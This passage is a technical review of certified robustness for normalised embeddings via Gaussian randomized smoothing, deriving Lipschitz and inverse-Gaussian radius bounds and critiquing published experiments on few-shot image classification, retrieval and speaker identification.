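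All these lower bounds have to hold at once. Splitting the permitted error probability of 0.001 equally among 1,117 rivals makes each confidence interval about 1.4 times as wide under the Hoeffding inequality, which Korzh and colleagues use to bound sampling error. Restoring the original width takes about twice as many noisy copies.

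## Averaging normalised embeddings under Gaussian noise

The remaining ingredient of the certified radius γ/L is the Lipschitz constant L. Pautov and colleagues obtain one for any normalised encoder by using the smoothed embedding

g(x) = E[f(x + ε)], with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I).

The noise ε is independent in every input coordinate, with standard deviation σ. Their first theorem states that if every f(x) has length one, then g is Lipschitz with constant

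L = √(2/π)/σ ≈ 0.798/σ.

The best argument for this approach is that it requires little of the encoder. The theorem holds for any architecture, weights or training method, so it applies to a network that someone else trained and that the user can only query. The encoder does not have to be continuous. Normalisation alone has no finite Lipschitz constant because z/|z| is singular at zero, but averaging smooths out the jump. The constant is also the same for every set of prototypes, so a few-shot classifier can add a class without a new bound. Normalisation also helps the proof, which needs a limit on the length of f(x), by setting that length to one.

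Brau and colleagues, who favour 1-Lipschitz networks, agree that smoothing can treat any base model as a black box. They object that the guarantee is only probabilistic and that each prediction takes a lot of computation.

### Proof of the Lipschitz bound

Let p be the density of the noise and v any unit vector in input space.

1. Substituting y = x + ε gives g(x) = ∫ f(y) p(y − x) dy. The input x now appears only in the Gaussian density, which is smooth, so g is differentiable even where f jumps.
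2. Differentiating the density in the direction v produces a factor v·(y − x)/σ². The rate of change of g in that direction is therefore E[f(x + ε)(v·ε)]/σ².
3. The length of a mean is at most the mean of the lengths. Since |f| = 1, the rate is at most E|v·ε|/σ².
4. Gaussian noise has the same distribution in every direction, so we can rotate the coordinates until v is the first axis. Then v·ε is a single noise coordinate with standard deviation σ, and its mean absolute value is σ√(2/π).
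5. The rate of change of g is therefore at most √(2/π)/σ at every point and in every direction. Integrating along the straight line from x to x′ gives |g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ L|x − x′|.

The printed proof has a wrong sign in the derivative and a stray rotation matrix in the integral, but neither affects the result. The proof also works if f(x) has norm less than one.

L does not depend on the number of pixels or the dimension of the embedding, but a careless proof would introduce both. Step 3 could bound |v·ε| by the length of the noise vector, which is about σ√D for an input with D coordinates. A colour image of 84 by 84 pixels has D = 21,168, so the constant would be about 145/σ, which is 182 times as large as L. Pautov and colleagues mention this as the obstacle to directly generalising earlier work on class probabilities. Bounding each coordinate of the embedding separately would multiply the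 constant by another √512 ≈ 23 for their 512-dimensional embeddings.

A shorter proof starts from the scalar result that smoothing a function with values between −1 and 1 gives the same Lipschitz constant L. For any unit vector w in embedding space, w·f takes values in that range, so w·g changes by at most L|x − x′| between x and x′. When w is parallel to g(x) − g(x′), the size of this change is |g(x) − g(x′)|, which proves the theorem.

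### How tight the constant is

No smaller constant works for all encoders. Take an encoder that outputs u on one side of a flat boundary in input space and −u on the other, where u is a unit vector. At a signed distance t from that boundary, the smoothed embedding is

g = (2Φ(t/σ) − 1)u,

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Its slope at t = 0 is 2/(σ√(2π)), which equals √(2/π)/σ. Wu, Zhang and Huang (2022), in *RetrievalGuard*, use the one-dimensional version of this encoder to show that a closely related bound is tight.

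Even here the slope reaches the Lipschitz constant only at the boundary, so the certificate becomes looser farther away. With prototypes u and −u, the certified radius is 0.48σ at t = 0.5σ, which is nearly exact, but only 1.20σ at t = 2σ.

Smoother encoders stay below the constant everywhere. Averaging the circle encoder f(x) = (cos ωx, sin ωx), whose own Lipschitz constant is ω, over noise gives

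g(x) = e^(−ω²σ²/2) · (cos ωx, sin ωx),

so the embedding keeps its direction but becomes shorter. The Lipschitz constant of g is ωe^(−ω²σ²/2). This is largest at ω = 1/σ, where it equals e^(−1/2)/σ ≈ 0.607/σ, about three quarters of what the theorem allows.

The theorem bounds the rate of change for every encoder, but smoothing a badly behaved encoder shrinks its margins. In the example, with ω = 1,000 and σ = 0.01, the smoothed embedding has a length of about 2 × 10⁻²². It is Lipschitz, but every margin is practically zero, and no realistic number of noisy copies would be enough to estimate its direction.

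More noise therefore does not always give a larger certified radius. With ω = 1, prototypes (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and input x = 0, the theorem certifies a radius of 0.55 for σ = 0.5, 0.76 for σ = 1 and 0.34 for σ = 2. The prediction changes only when x has moved by π/2 ≈ 1.57, whatever the value of σ.

### The largest radius the theorem can certify

If all prototypes have length one, the embedding margin γ is at most the length of g, which never exceeds one. The certified radius is therefore at most

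σ√(π/2) ≈ 1.253σ.

An embedding that coincides with its own prototype reaches this value if the rival prototype points the opposite way. If the two prototypes form an angle θ, the margin at the prototype is sin(θ/2):

| Angle between prototypes | Margin at the prototype | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 20° | 0.17 | 0.22σ |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.63σ |
| 90° | 0.71 | 0.886σ |
| 120° | 0.87 | 1.09σ |
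| 180° | 1.00 | 1.253σ |

For angles below 180°, an embedding can exceed these values by lying beyond its prototype, on the side away from the rival. With prototypes (1, 0) and (0, 1), the embedding (0.71, −0.71) belongs to the first class and has a margin of one. The possible excess shrinks with more classes. For five prototypes at right angles to one another, the best possible position gives a margin of √(5/8) ≈ 0.79 and a radius of 0.99σ.

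The 1.253σ ceiling applies to one-shot classification, where each prototype is a single normalised embedding. If the prototypes are instead unnormalised means of several embeddings, they usually differ in length, so the boundary between them may not pass through the origin and the margin can exceed one.

The ceiling comes from the proof technique. If g has length one, then f must give the same output for almost every noisy copy of the input. Gaussian noise has positive density everywhere, so f must be constant almost everywhere. No perturbation could then change the smoothed prediction, yet the theorem certifies a radius of only 1.253σ.

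A larger radius requires more noise. Suppose the pixel values of an 84 by 84 colour image run from zero to one. With σ = 1, the noise's standard deviation equals the full range of pixel values. The largest possible radius is then 1.253, which allows each value to change by 0.0086 if all change equally, or about two of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image.

### Estimating the smoothed embedding

Pautov and colleagues estimate g(x) by averaging f over n noisy copies of x, because g(x) cannot be computed exactly for a deep encoder. They then need confidence intervals for the distances from g(x) to the prototypes.

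Averaging the distances from the individual embeddings to a prototype would give the wrong value for the distance from g to that prototype. Suppose f(x + ε) is (1, 0) or (−1, 0) with equal probability. Then g is the origin, which is at distance 1 from the prototype (0, 1), but each individual embedding is at distance √2 ≈ 1.41. Averaging the embeddings before measuring the distance reduces this bias but does not remove it.

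Pautov and colleagues remove it by splitting the noisy copies into two independent batches. If ĝ₁ and ĝ₂ are the two batch means, then

E[(ĝ₁ − c)·(ĝ₂ − c)] = |g − c|²,

because the mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means. They bound the sampling error with the Hoeffding inequality, which requires only that each term stay within a known range. Expanding the product gives three random terms, each with a permitted error probability of α/3. With the range of 4 that they use, the half-width for each term is √(8 ln(6/α)/n), or about 0.26 for n = 1,000 and α = 0.001. That is wide for a squared distance that can never exceed 4.

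The second batch is unnecessary for classifying and computing the margin. The squared distance from a single batch mean to c is too large by (1 − |g|²)/n on average, but this excess is the same for every class, so it cancels in the difference |g − c_k|² − |g − c_1|², which is all the formula for γ_k requires. A simpler method is to record the inner product of f(x + ε) with (c_1 − c_k)/|c_1 − c_k| for each copy. Since these values lie between −1 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound on γ_k directly. For a single rival and α = 0.001, the deduction from the margin is about 0.12 with 1,000 copies and 0.012 with 100,000, which reduces the certified radius by 0.15σ and 0.015σ respectively.

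The published procedure has two stages:

1. The first algorithm starts with 1,000 noisy copies and computes an interval for the distance to every prototype. If the interval of one prototype lies entirely below all the others, it returns that class. Otherwise it increases the number of copies by 1,000 and tries again, up to a maximum of 500,000, after which it abstains.
2. The second algorithm runs the first one to find the nearest prototype, then runs it again without that prototype to find the runner-up. It returns a lower confidence bound on the distance to the boundary between the two, and dividing that bound by L gives the certified radius.

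Abstaining reduces certified accuracy very little except at very small radii. With 500,000 copies, the three half-widths add up to about 0.035, so the algorithm fails to separate two prototypes only if their squared distances from g differ by less than about 0.07. For prototypes at distance 1 from each other, this happens only when the margin is below 0.035 and the radius is below 0.044σ.

### Repeated looks at a growing sample

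Pautov and colleagues give Kα as the error probability of the first algorithm, where K is the number of classes. Each of the K intervals misses the true distance with probability at most α, and the answer is reliable if none does. For five classes and α = 0.001, Kα is 0.5%. Adding the error probability of the lower bound on the margin brings their total to α + Kα − Kα², or about 0.6%. This total omits the second search, which relies on K − 1 further intervals and brings the sum to about 1%.

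All of these figures assume that the intervals are checked only once. But the algorithm checks them after every increase in n and stops the first time they separate, so each check is another chance to stop because of random error. This breaks a rule that Voráček (2024) explains in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*: a test with error probability α uses all of the allowed error probability, leaving none for a second test on the same input.

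With up to 500 looks, the error probabilities allowed in the first search add up to 500 × 0.5% = 250%, which gives no guarantee. Most images need fewer than 10,000 copies, but even ten looks add up to 5%. The true error rate is probably much lower because Hoeffding intervals are conservative, but the stated Kα is still unproven. A better proof could not justify the rule for an unlimited sample, because by the law of the iterated logarithm, intervals that shrink in proportion to 1/√n eventually miss the true value if the checking never stops.

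This can be corrected without many more copies. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) describes a procedure with s steps, each on fresh and much larger samples, that allows each step an error of only α/s. Splitting α evenly over 500 looks would make the Hoeffding intervals 31% wider. It is better to look less often, doubling the number of copies each time. Getting from 1,000 to 500,000 copies then takes ten looks, and the intervals become only 12% wider. Restoring the original width takes about 26% more copies.

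Voráček removes the need to fix a maximum sample size. The method checks only when the sample size is a power of two, n = 2^k, and allows each check an error probability of α/(k(k + 1)). These probabilities add up to at most α however long sampling continues, and the intervals are as narrow as possible up to a constant factor.

Voráček tested the schedule on majority-vote smoothing for CIFAR-10, where the task was to decide whether an image is robust at a given radius. At radius 0.5, the schedule needed 635 noisy copies on average, compared with 1,976 for the stepwise procedure. At radius 2, it needed 2,670, compared with 4,623. A second method, based on a hypothetical betting game, needed slightly fewer, with 531 at radius 0.5 and 2,130 at radius 2. The published betting method handles only yes-or-no outcomes such as votes, but the doubling schedule works with any valid confidence interval,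 including those for embeddings.

### Experiments on few-shot image classification

Pautov and colleagues tested their method on three standard few-shot datasets, each of which keeps the test classes out of training:

- CUB-200-2011 has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 100 species for training and 100 for testing. Many of the species look alike.
- *mini*ImageNet has 600 images of 84 by 84 pixels in each category, with 64 categories for training, 16 for validation and 20 for testing.
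- CIFAR-FS is a subset of CIFAR-100, with 64 categories for training and 20 for testing.

The encoder was ConvNet-4, the small network of Snell and colleagues, with an extra layer that produces 512-dimensional embeddings. The researchers trained it on tasks with five classes and one or five labelled examples per class ("5-way, 1-shot" and "5-way, 5-shot"), adding Gaussian noise of unit variance with probability 0.3. They certified 500 images per dataset, by default with σ = 1, α = 0.001 and 1,000 copies in the first batch.

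They plot certified accuracy against the radius for several values of σ. With one labelled example, the prototypes have length one, so a correctly computed curve for σ = 1 must reach zero by a radius of 1.253. If the code follows the printed formula for γ, with its squared denominator, the curves are distorted, because every embedding that coincides with its prototype gets a margin of 0.5, and therefore a radius of 0.627σ, however close the nearest other prototype is. Overstated radii seem most likely on CUB-200-2011, because its species are similar.

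Abstentions do not depend on that formula. The table gives the percentage of test images for which the first algorithm found no nearest prototype at α = 0.001:

| Dataset | 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|
| CUB-200-2011 | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-FS | 2.2% | 3.4% |
| *mini*ImageNet | 2.2% | 2.9% |

The rate ranged from 1.2% to 3.8% across all settings. Reducing α from 0.01 to 0.0001 raised it by at most 0.8 percentage points. A small increase is expected because the width of a Hoeffding interval grows only with the square root of ln(1/α), and the affected images are almost equally far from two prototypes.

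The researchers also attacked the models, using σ = 1 for CUB-200-2011 and CIFAR-FS and σ = 0.5 for *mini*ImageNet. Random perturbations of a fixed length were ineffective even against the encoder without smoothing. Against the smoothed model, they first used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step according to the signs of the gradient. They averaged the gradient over noisy copies of the input and report that the attack had little effect. Projected gradient descent (PGD) with 20 smaller steps, which they tried in the one-shot setting, was more effective, especially for large perturbations, but the smoothed models still performed well.

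An attack gives an upper limit on robustness, and the certificate gives a lower limit. The gap between them could mean that the certificate underestimates robustness, as the circle example suggests, or that the attacks were weak. The attacks may have been weak because following the gradient itself is more efficient than following its signs when the perturbation's Euclidean length is limited. Each PGD step was also one twentieth of the allowed length, so the attack reached the limit only if all 20 steps pointed the same way. These tests are therefore poor evidence for robustness beyond the certified radius.

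In these experiments, the smoothed models were less accurate on unperturbed images and less robust to attack when trained without noise. So although the theorem holds for any encoder, one trained without noise may have margins too small to be useful.

### The parallel result for image retrieval

Wu and colleagues published a very similar idea in the same year for image retrieval. They call a query successful if the nearest stored image has the same label, and their certificate guarantees that this stays true. The nearest image may change, as long as its replacement belongs to the same class.

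Their proof compares two inputs directly, without a derivative. The smoothed embeddings g(x) and g(y) are averages of the same function under two Gaussian densities, one centred at x and the other at y. The region where the first density is higher contributes an excess of Φ(t/2σ) − Φ(−t/2σ), where t = |x − y|, and the region where the second is higher contributes an equal deficit. If no embedding is longer than F, each part moves the average by at most F times that amount, so

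|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ 2F(Φ(t/2σ) − Φ(−t/2σ)).

For small t, this bound matches that of Pautov and colleagues, with the same constant √(2/π)/σ when F = 1. For large t, it levels off at 2F, the greatest possible distance between two vectors of length at most F.

The margin in *RetrievalGuard* is the cruder one from the triangle inequality. Let d be the distance from the query to the nearest stored image of another class minus the distance to the nearest one of its own class. The result is safe as long as the embedding moves by less than d/2, which gives the certified radius

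r = 2σΦ⁻¹(1/2 + d/(8F)).

Wu and colleagues' curved bound hardly improves the radius over the straight line. They stress how much tighter it is when t is moderately large, but with F = 1 the safe movement d/2 is never more than one, and the curve is still nearly straight over that range. At d/2 = 0.5 the radius is 0.637σ instead of 0.627σ, and at the maximum, d/2 = 1, it is 1.349σ instead of 1.253σ, a gain of 8%.

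The choice of margin matters more, because for similar classes the crude margin can be only a third of the exact distance to the boundary. A retrieval system could use the exact distances without extra runs of the encoder, by taking the nearest stored image of the right class and computing γ_k against every stored image of another class.

Sampling adds a further deduction. Wu and colleagues smooth the stored images as well as the query, and subtract an allowance for errors in all the estimates:

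4√(8F² ln(4(m + 1)/α)/(3n)),

where m is the embedding dimension. The dimension enters only through a logarithm, so it has little effect. With m = 128, α = 0.01 and F = 1, the formula deducts 0.22 from d for n = 10,000 and 0.068 for n = 100,000.

More than half of this deduction can be avoided by treating the stored vectors as fixed reference points. They can be treated this way, even if they are imperfect estimates of something else, because the deployed system compares queries with these vectors and an attacker who alters the query does not change them. Only the query's sampling error then remains, so the deduction at n = 100,000 falls from 0.068 to 0.032. This also closes a small gap in the proof, which applies an error bound for a stored image chosen in advance to one chosen using the noisy estimates.

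The main experiments used Online-Products, which has 120,053 product photographs, with 11,318 classes for training and another 1,000 for testing. The encoder was a ResNet50, a much larger network than ConvNet-4, with normalised 128-dimensional embeddings. Wu and colleagues tried σ = 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 and drew 100,000 noisy copies of each image. At σ = 1, about 4% of the images had a correct estimated nearest neighbour but no certificate, because the sampling allowance exceeded their margin. The share was 14% with 10,000 copies. Increasing the number of copies from 1,000 to 100,000 improved the certified results substantially, but another tenfold increase added little.

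As σ rose, the method could certify larger radii, but fewer queries had a correct certified result at small radii. Encoders trained on noisy images did better than ordinary ones at every noise level because the noise is so large. Each image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values between zero and one, so at σ = 1 a typical noise vector has length √150,528 ≈ 388, the distance between a completely black image and a completely white one. Training only on clean photographs does not prepare an encoder to produce useful embeddings for images so far from its training data.

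## Larger radii from the same average: the inverse Gaussian bound

The radius γ/L is the distance the input must shift for the smoothed embedding g to reach the decision boundary if g moves at its maximum rate, √(2/π)/σ, all the way. An embedding that starts far from the boundary cannot sustain that rate. If g has length close to one, almost all noisy copies of the input have nearly the same embedding, and a small shift of the input changes only a few of these embeddings. A bound that accounts for this gives a larger certified radius with the same encoder, noise and average.

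### A bound on smoothed scores

Let s be any function that gives each input a score between 0 and 1, and let p(x) = E[s(x + ε)] be its average under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The function Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is then Lipschitz with constant 1/σ, so changing the input by δ lowers Φ⁻¹(p) by at most |δ|/σ.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) used this lemma in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* to give a shorter proof of a known guarantee for majority voting. In their proof, s is 1 if the classifier picks a certain class and 0 otherwise, but the lemma holds for any score in the range, including one computed from an embedding.

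*Feature-Space Smoothing* gives a proof for every σ. Write h for the standard normal density.

1. The rate of change of p in a unit direction v is E[s(x + ε)(v·ε)]/σ², by the same calculation as for the smoothed embedding.
2. Among all scores with average p, the one that makes this rate largest is 1 where v·ε is largest and 0 elsewhere. It is 1 on the half-space v·ε ≥ −σΦ⁻¹(p), which the noise hits with probability p.
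3. For that score, the rate equals h(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ.
4. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/h(Φ⁻¹(p)). Multiplying the two cancels h and leaves 1/σ.

The printed proof has a stray factor of 1/σ in the derivative of Φ, which does not affect the result.

The bound improves because the limit on the score's rate of change in step 3 falls from 0.40/σ at p = 0.5 to 0.10/σ at p = 0.95.

### The certified radius

Korzh and colleagues turned the lemma into a certificate for normalised embeddings. Let c_1 be the nearest prototype and c_k a rival, both of length one, and let w = (c_1 − c_k)/|c_1 − c_k| be the unit vector that points from the rival to the nearest prototype. Give each noisy copy the score

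s = (1 + f(x + ε)·w)/2.

This lies between 0 and 1 because f and w both have length one, so normalisation again supplies the limit that the proof needs. Averaging the scores replaces f by g, and g·w is the distance γ_k from g to the boundary. The average score is therefore (1 + γ_k)/2. On the boundary it is 1/2, and Φ⁻¹(1/2) = 0, so the input has to move at least

r_k = σΦ⁻¹((1 + γ_k)/2)

before the rival can catch up. The certified radius is the smallest r_k over all rivals, or σΦ⁻¹((1 + γ)/2).

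For small margins this is almost the same as the radius from the global constant. Expanding it in powers of γ gives

r = σ√(π/2) · (γ + πγ³/12 + …),

where the first term is the older radius γ/L. The remaining coefficients are all positive, so the new radius is always the larger of the two.

| Margin γ | Radius from the global constant | Inverse Gaussian bound | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.125σ | 0.126σ | 0.3% |
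| 0.25 | 0.313σ | 0.319σ | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.627σ | 0.674σ | 7.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.877σ | 1.036σ | 18% |
| 0.9 | 1.128σ | 1.645σ | 46% |
| 0.99 | 1.241σ | 2.576σ | 108% |

The ceiling of 1.253σ is gone: as γ approaches one, the radius grows without limit.

The new radius is exact for some encoders. The encoder that outputs u on one side of a flat boundary and −u on the other has γ = 2Φ(t/σ) − 1 at distance t from the boundary, so r = t. At t = 2σ, the global constant certified only 1.20σ. For smoother encoders, the new radius is still conservative. For the circle encoder with ω = 1 and σ = 1, it rises from 0.76 to 0.85, but the prediction changes only at 1.57.

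The formula needs an adjustment if the prototypes differ in length, as plain class means do. The boundary then lies at g·w = b instead of zero, where b = (|c_1|² − |c_k|²)/(2|c_1 − c_k|), and the same lemma gives

r_k = σ[Φ⁻¹((1 + g·w)/2) − Φ⁻¹((1 + b)/2)].

Inserting the margin into the simpler formula can overstate the radius. With g·w = 0.25 and b = −0.25, the margin is 0.5 and the simpler formula gives 0.674σ, but the radius is 0.637σ. *RetrievalGuard* also gives 0.637σ for a margin of 0.5, because its bound does not use the position of the boundary and so must hold for the worst position.

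Sampling error also reduces the radius more at large margins, where Φ⁻¹ is steep. Korzh and colleagues subtract an allowance from the estimated average score, which is about 0.006 for 100,000 noisy copies and α = 0.001. This lowers the radius by 0.015σ if γ is close to zero and by 0.057σ if γ = 0.9. With this allowance, the radius can be no more than 2.5σ, even for an encoder unaffected by the noise.

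### Experiments on speaker identification

Korzh and colleagues tested the certificate on VoxCeleb1 and VoxCeleb2, two large collections of recorded speech. They used two existing encoders:

- ECAPA-TDNN works on spectrograms and produces 192-dimensional embeddings. It identified 95.0% of the speakers correctly without smoothing.
- The Pyannote model works on the raw waveform and produces 512-dimensional embeddings. Its accuracy was 88.3%.

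By default they enrolled 1,118 speakers with five recordings each and tested on three-second recordings from 118 speakers. They used a noise level of σ = 0.01, at most 100,000 noisy copies, and α = 0.001. This noise only slightly reduced the encoders' ability to tell speakers apart. The equal error rate, at which false acceptances and false rejections are equally common, rose from 0.34% to 0.89% for ECAPA-TDNN and from 1.17% to 1.40% for Pyannote.

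More noise allowed larger certified radii but lowered accuracy. Enrolling more speakers made certification harder, and adding recordings per speaker helped only up to a certain number.

Korzh and colleagues report that the new certificate gave a "marginal improvement" over the method of Pautov and colleagues in every setting. The theory predicts a small gain, because most of the radii they plot for σ = 0.01 are below 0.005, or 0.5σ, and at that radius the new bound exceeds the old one by only 4%. The squared denominator in their formula for the older radius can easily have a larger effect than that, so the measured difference is weak evidence of how the two bounds compare.

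The radii are tiny for audio. A three-second recording at 16 kHz has 48,000 samples. If amplitudes run from −1 to 1, changing every sample by one step of 16-bit audio moves the recording a distance of 0.0067, which is larger than most of the plotted radii.

A radius for audio also means little without the loudness and length of the recording. Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, therefore recommend reporting it as a signal-to-noise ratio,

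20 log₁₀(|x|/r) decibels,

where a lower value means a stronger certificate. They certified two sound classifiers by majority vote, with every recording scaled to the same average power. At σ = 0.01 the median radius was 0.032 both for one-second keywords and for five-second environmental sounds. But this corresponds to 71.9 decibels for the keywords and 78.9 for the longer sounds, so the same radius is a weaker guarantee for the longer recordings. For comparison, a radius of 0.004 for a three-second recording with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.1 corresponds to about 75 decibels.

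Korzh and colleagues also attacked the models with projected gradient descent and other methods. Accuracy under attack was much higher than certified accuracy, although they caution that stronger attacks exist. They also note that the certificate covers only one recording, so a perturbation that does not change the result for that recording may change it for another recording of the same speaker.

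### Error probability with a thousand speakers

The algorithm computes a confidence interval for the distance to each of the K centroids, then a lower bound on the radius. Korzh and colleagues allow each of these K + 1 steps an error probability of α and give the total as

1 − (1 − α)^(K+1).

With α = 0.001 and K = 1,118, this is about 0.67, so the stated guarantee allows the algorithm to be wrong about two times out of three. With the largest set of speakers, more than 7,000, it is over 0.999. Even at α = 0.0001, the smallest value they tried, it is 0.11 for 1,118 speakers.

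The formula is also slightly too optimistic because it multiplies the probabilities as if the intervals were independent, although they all use the same noisy copies. Without independence, the safe bound on the probability that at least one interval fails is the sum (K + 1)α. At the default settings this is 1.119, which is above 1 and so guarantees nothing.

To get a proven error rate, the algorithm must divide α among the K + 1 steps, and again among its repeated checks of the growing sample. Korzh and colleagues found that changing α had little effect on certified accuracy, so the correction should reduce it only slightly.

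### Why the two nearest centroids are not enough

Korzh and colleagues use only the two centroids nearest to the smoothed embedding. Their proof shows that the nearest centroid stays closer than the second-nearest throughout the radius. It does not rule out a third centroid becoming closer than both, which does happen with a simple encoder.

This example uses the same three unit prototypes as before, at 0°, 60° and −75°. A plane divides the input space, and the encoder outputs the unit vector at 42.8° on one side and at −117.8° on the other. The input x lies on the 42.8° side, 0.137σ from the plane.

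1. A noisy copy of x stays on the first side with probability Φ(0.137) = 0.5545. The smoothed embedding is the corresponding weighted average of the two outputs, which is about (0.199, −0.017). It has length 0.20 and points towards −5°.
2. The two nearest prototypes are again those at 0° and 60°. The distance to the boundary with 60° is 0.1146, so the two-centroid certificate gives a radius of σΦ⁻¹(0.5573) = 0.144σ.
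3. Now move x by 0.137σ, straight onto the plane. Both outputs are then equally likely, and the smoothed embedding points towards −37.5°, exactly on the boundary between 0° and −75°.
4. Any further movement changes the class to −75°, although the input is still inside the certified radius.

The radius from the global constant also fails if computed from the same two prototypes, because it is 0.1436σ and the class changes at 0.137σ. Checking every rival prototype fixes both certificates. The distance to the boundary with the prototype at −75° is 0.1074, which gives an inverse Gaussian radius of 0.135σ, just below the point where the class changes.

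The overstatement is about 5% here, but it can be much larger for other arrangements. Korzh and colleagues do not report how often the nearest boundary belonged to a third speaker, so nobody can tell from their results how many certified radii are too large.

### Certifying similarity to the clean embedding

*Feature-Space Smoothing* applies the same lemma differently, first certifying that the smoothed embedding of an attacked input stays similar to f(x), the embedding of the clean input without noise. This guarantee does not depend on any prototypes, so several classifiers can share it.

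Let q = g(x)·f(x) be the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of noisy copies and the clean embedding. For every change δ to the input, the cosine similarity between g(x + δ) and f(x) is then at least

2Φ(Φ⁻¹((1 + q)/2) − |δ|/σ) − 1,

provided that this number is positive. With q = 0.9, for example, a change of 0.5σ leaves a similarity of at least 0.75.

The proof fixes u = f(x) and scores any input y by (1 + f(y)·u)/2:

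1. The score lies between 0 and 1, and its smoothed value at x is (1 + q)/2.
2. By the lemma, Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed value falls by at most |δ|/σ. Solving for the inner product shows that g(x + δ)·u is at least the number above.
3. Cosine similarity divides this inner product by the length of g(x + δ), which is at most one. Dividing a positive number by something no greater than one cannot make it smaller.

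To certify a prediction, the method works out how similar to f(x) a vector on the decision boundary can be. Suppose all prototypes have length one and f(x) lies at a distance m from the nearest boundary, taken over all rivals. The cosine similarity between f(x) and any vector on a boundary is then at most κ = √(1 − m²). The prediction is safe as long as the certified similarity is above κ, which gives the radius

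R = σ[Φ⁻¹((1 + q)/2) − Φ⁻¹((1 + κ)/2)].

*Feature-Space Smoothing* states this result for image-text retrieval, where the prototypes are the embeddings of candidate captions. The result covers every rival prototype, so the two-centroid counterexample does not affect it. Its certificate guarantees that smoothing and an attack together do not change the class of the clean embedding, whereas the certificate of Korzh and colleagues guarantees that an attack does not change the class of the smoothed embedding.

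### When the detour through the clean embedding pays off

Which of the two radii is larger depends mainly on how much the noise disturbs the embedding. Take prototypes (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a clean embedding equal to the first. The boundary is 45° away, so κ = 0.707. Suppose smoothing shortens the embedding to length q without changing its direction.

With q = 0.99, the noise has little effect. The bound through the clean embedding gives R = (2.576 − 1.052)σ = 1.52σ. The direct bound uses the margin 0.99 × 0.707 = 0.70 and gives only 1.04σ.

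With q = 0.9, the order reverses. The bound through the clean embedding gives (1.645 − 1.052)σ = 0.59σ, while the direct bound, with a margin of 0.636, gives 0.91σ. The two bounds are equal at q ≈ 0.96.

The direct bound uses only how far the embeddings of the noisy copies lie towards the correct side of the boundary. In this example the clean embedding scores just 0.707, so the average can be 0.70 even if some copies lie far on the wrong side. If the average similarity to the clean embedding is 0.99, few such copies are possible. But the bound based on this similarity also protects against movements that do not lead towards the boundary, which makes the certified radius much smaller if the noise has already moved the embedding noticeably.

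The loss is worst for small margins. If the boundary is 10° away, κ is 0.985, and an embedding with q = 0.9 gets no certificate. The direct bound still gives a radius of 0.20σ.

Both bounds are special cases of a more general one. The proof works for any fixed unit vector u in place of f(x), provided u lies on the correct side of the boundary. Setting u = w makes κ zero and gives the direct bound. A system can therefore compute both radii for each rival from the same noisy copies, keep the larger one, and take the smallest result over all rivals. The only drawback is that the two estimates must share the permitted error probability.

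### Making existing encoders less sensitive to noise

The certificate requires embeddings that barely change under noise, which large pretrained encoders do not provide. *Feature-Space Smoothing* adds two small networks and leaves the encoder itself unchanged:

- A denoiser with about ten million parameters removes noise from the image before the encoder sees it.
- A "smoothness mapper" adds a correction to the embedding afterwards, to bring it closer to the clean one.

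The printed formula averages the corrected embeddings without rescaling them. Adding the correction changes their length, so they must be rescaled to length one before averaging for the proof to hold.

The researchers trained these networks on 5,000 images from 50 ImageNet classes and tested them on 2,500 other images from the same classes, with 10,000 noisy copies per image. Besides CLIP, they used SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP, two other image encoders trained with text. The table gives the average radius within which the cosine similarity to the clean embedding stays above 0.5.

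| Encoder | σ = 0.25, encoder alone | σ = 0.25, with both networks | σ = 0.5, encoder alone | σ = 0.5, with both networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.118 | 0.267 | 0.101 | 0.455 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.130 | 0.304 | 0.134 | 0.514 |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.068 | 0.248 | 0.009 | 0.363 |

Without the added networks, doubling the noise hardly increases the radius for SigLIP 2 and reduces it for the other two, because the embeddings of very noisy images no longer resemble those of the clean images. At σ = 0.5, a radius of 0.101 corresponds to an average similarity of q = 0.62, and a radius of 0.455 to q = 0.89.

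The researchers trained a single layer with one prototype per class to classify the ImageNet images. The results below are for this layer at σ = 0.5 with both added networks.

| Encoder | Certified accuracy at radius 0 | At radius 0.5 | At radius 1.0 | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 86.7% | 72.6% | 50.0% | 0.82 |
| SigLIP 2 | 91.3% | 81.3% | 64.0% | 1.14 |
| EVA-CLIP | 86.4% | 71.3% | 57.3% | 0.91 |

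These radii are larger than those for similarity because an embedding can move far without crossing a boundary. For CLIP, the denoiser alone raised the average radius from 0.34 to 0.73 and the mapper alone raised it to 0.62, so the denoiser provides most of the benefit of using both. Majority voting with the same encoders produced similar average radii of 0.83 for CLIP, 1.23 for SigLIP 2 and 0.83 for EVA-CLIP.

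Retrieval was much harder. The models had to find the right caption for photographs from COCO, a standard collection of captioned images, without a newly trained layer. At σ = 0.25, CLIP found a correct caption for 56.1% of the clean images, but its certified accuracy was 19.6% at a radius of 0.125 and 10.8% at 0.25. SigLIP 2 did better, with 67.7%, 27.3% and 20.6%. Many captions describe similar scenes, so the boundaries are close to the clean embedding and κ is close to one. The direct bound has the advantage here, and it might well certify more of these retrievals from the same noisy copies.

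### Estimated radii and attacks

The largest of these radii are probably better read as estimates than as certificates. *Feature-Space Smoothing* describes a lower confidence bound for the majority-vote baseline, but none for its own average similarity. The omission matters because Φ⁻¹ is steep near one. With 10,000 noisy copies and α = 0.001, the Hoeffding inequality would deduct 0.019 from (1 + q)/2, so even a perfectly stable encoder with the widest possible margin could get a radius of at most 2.08σ.

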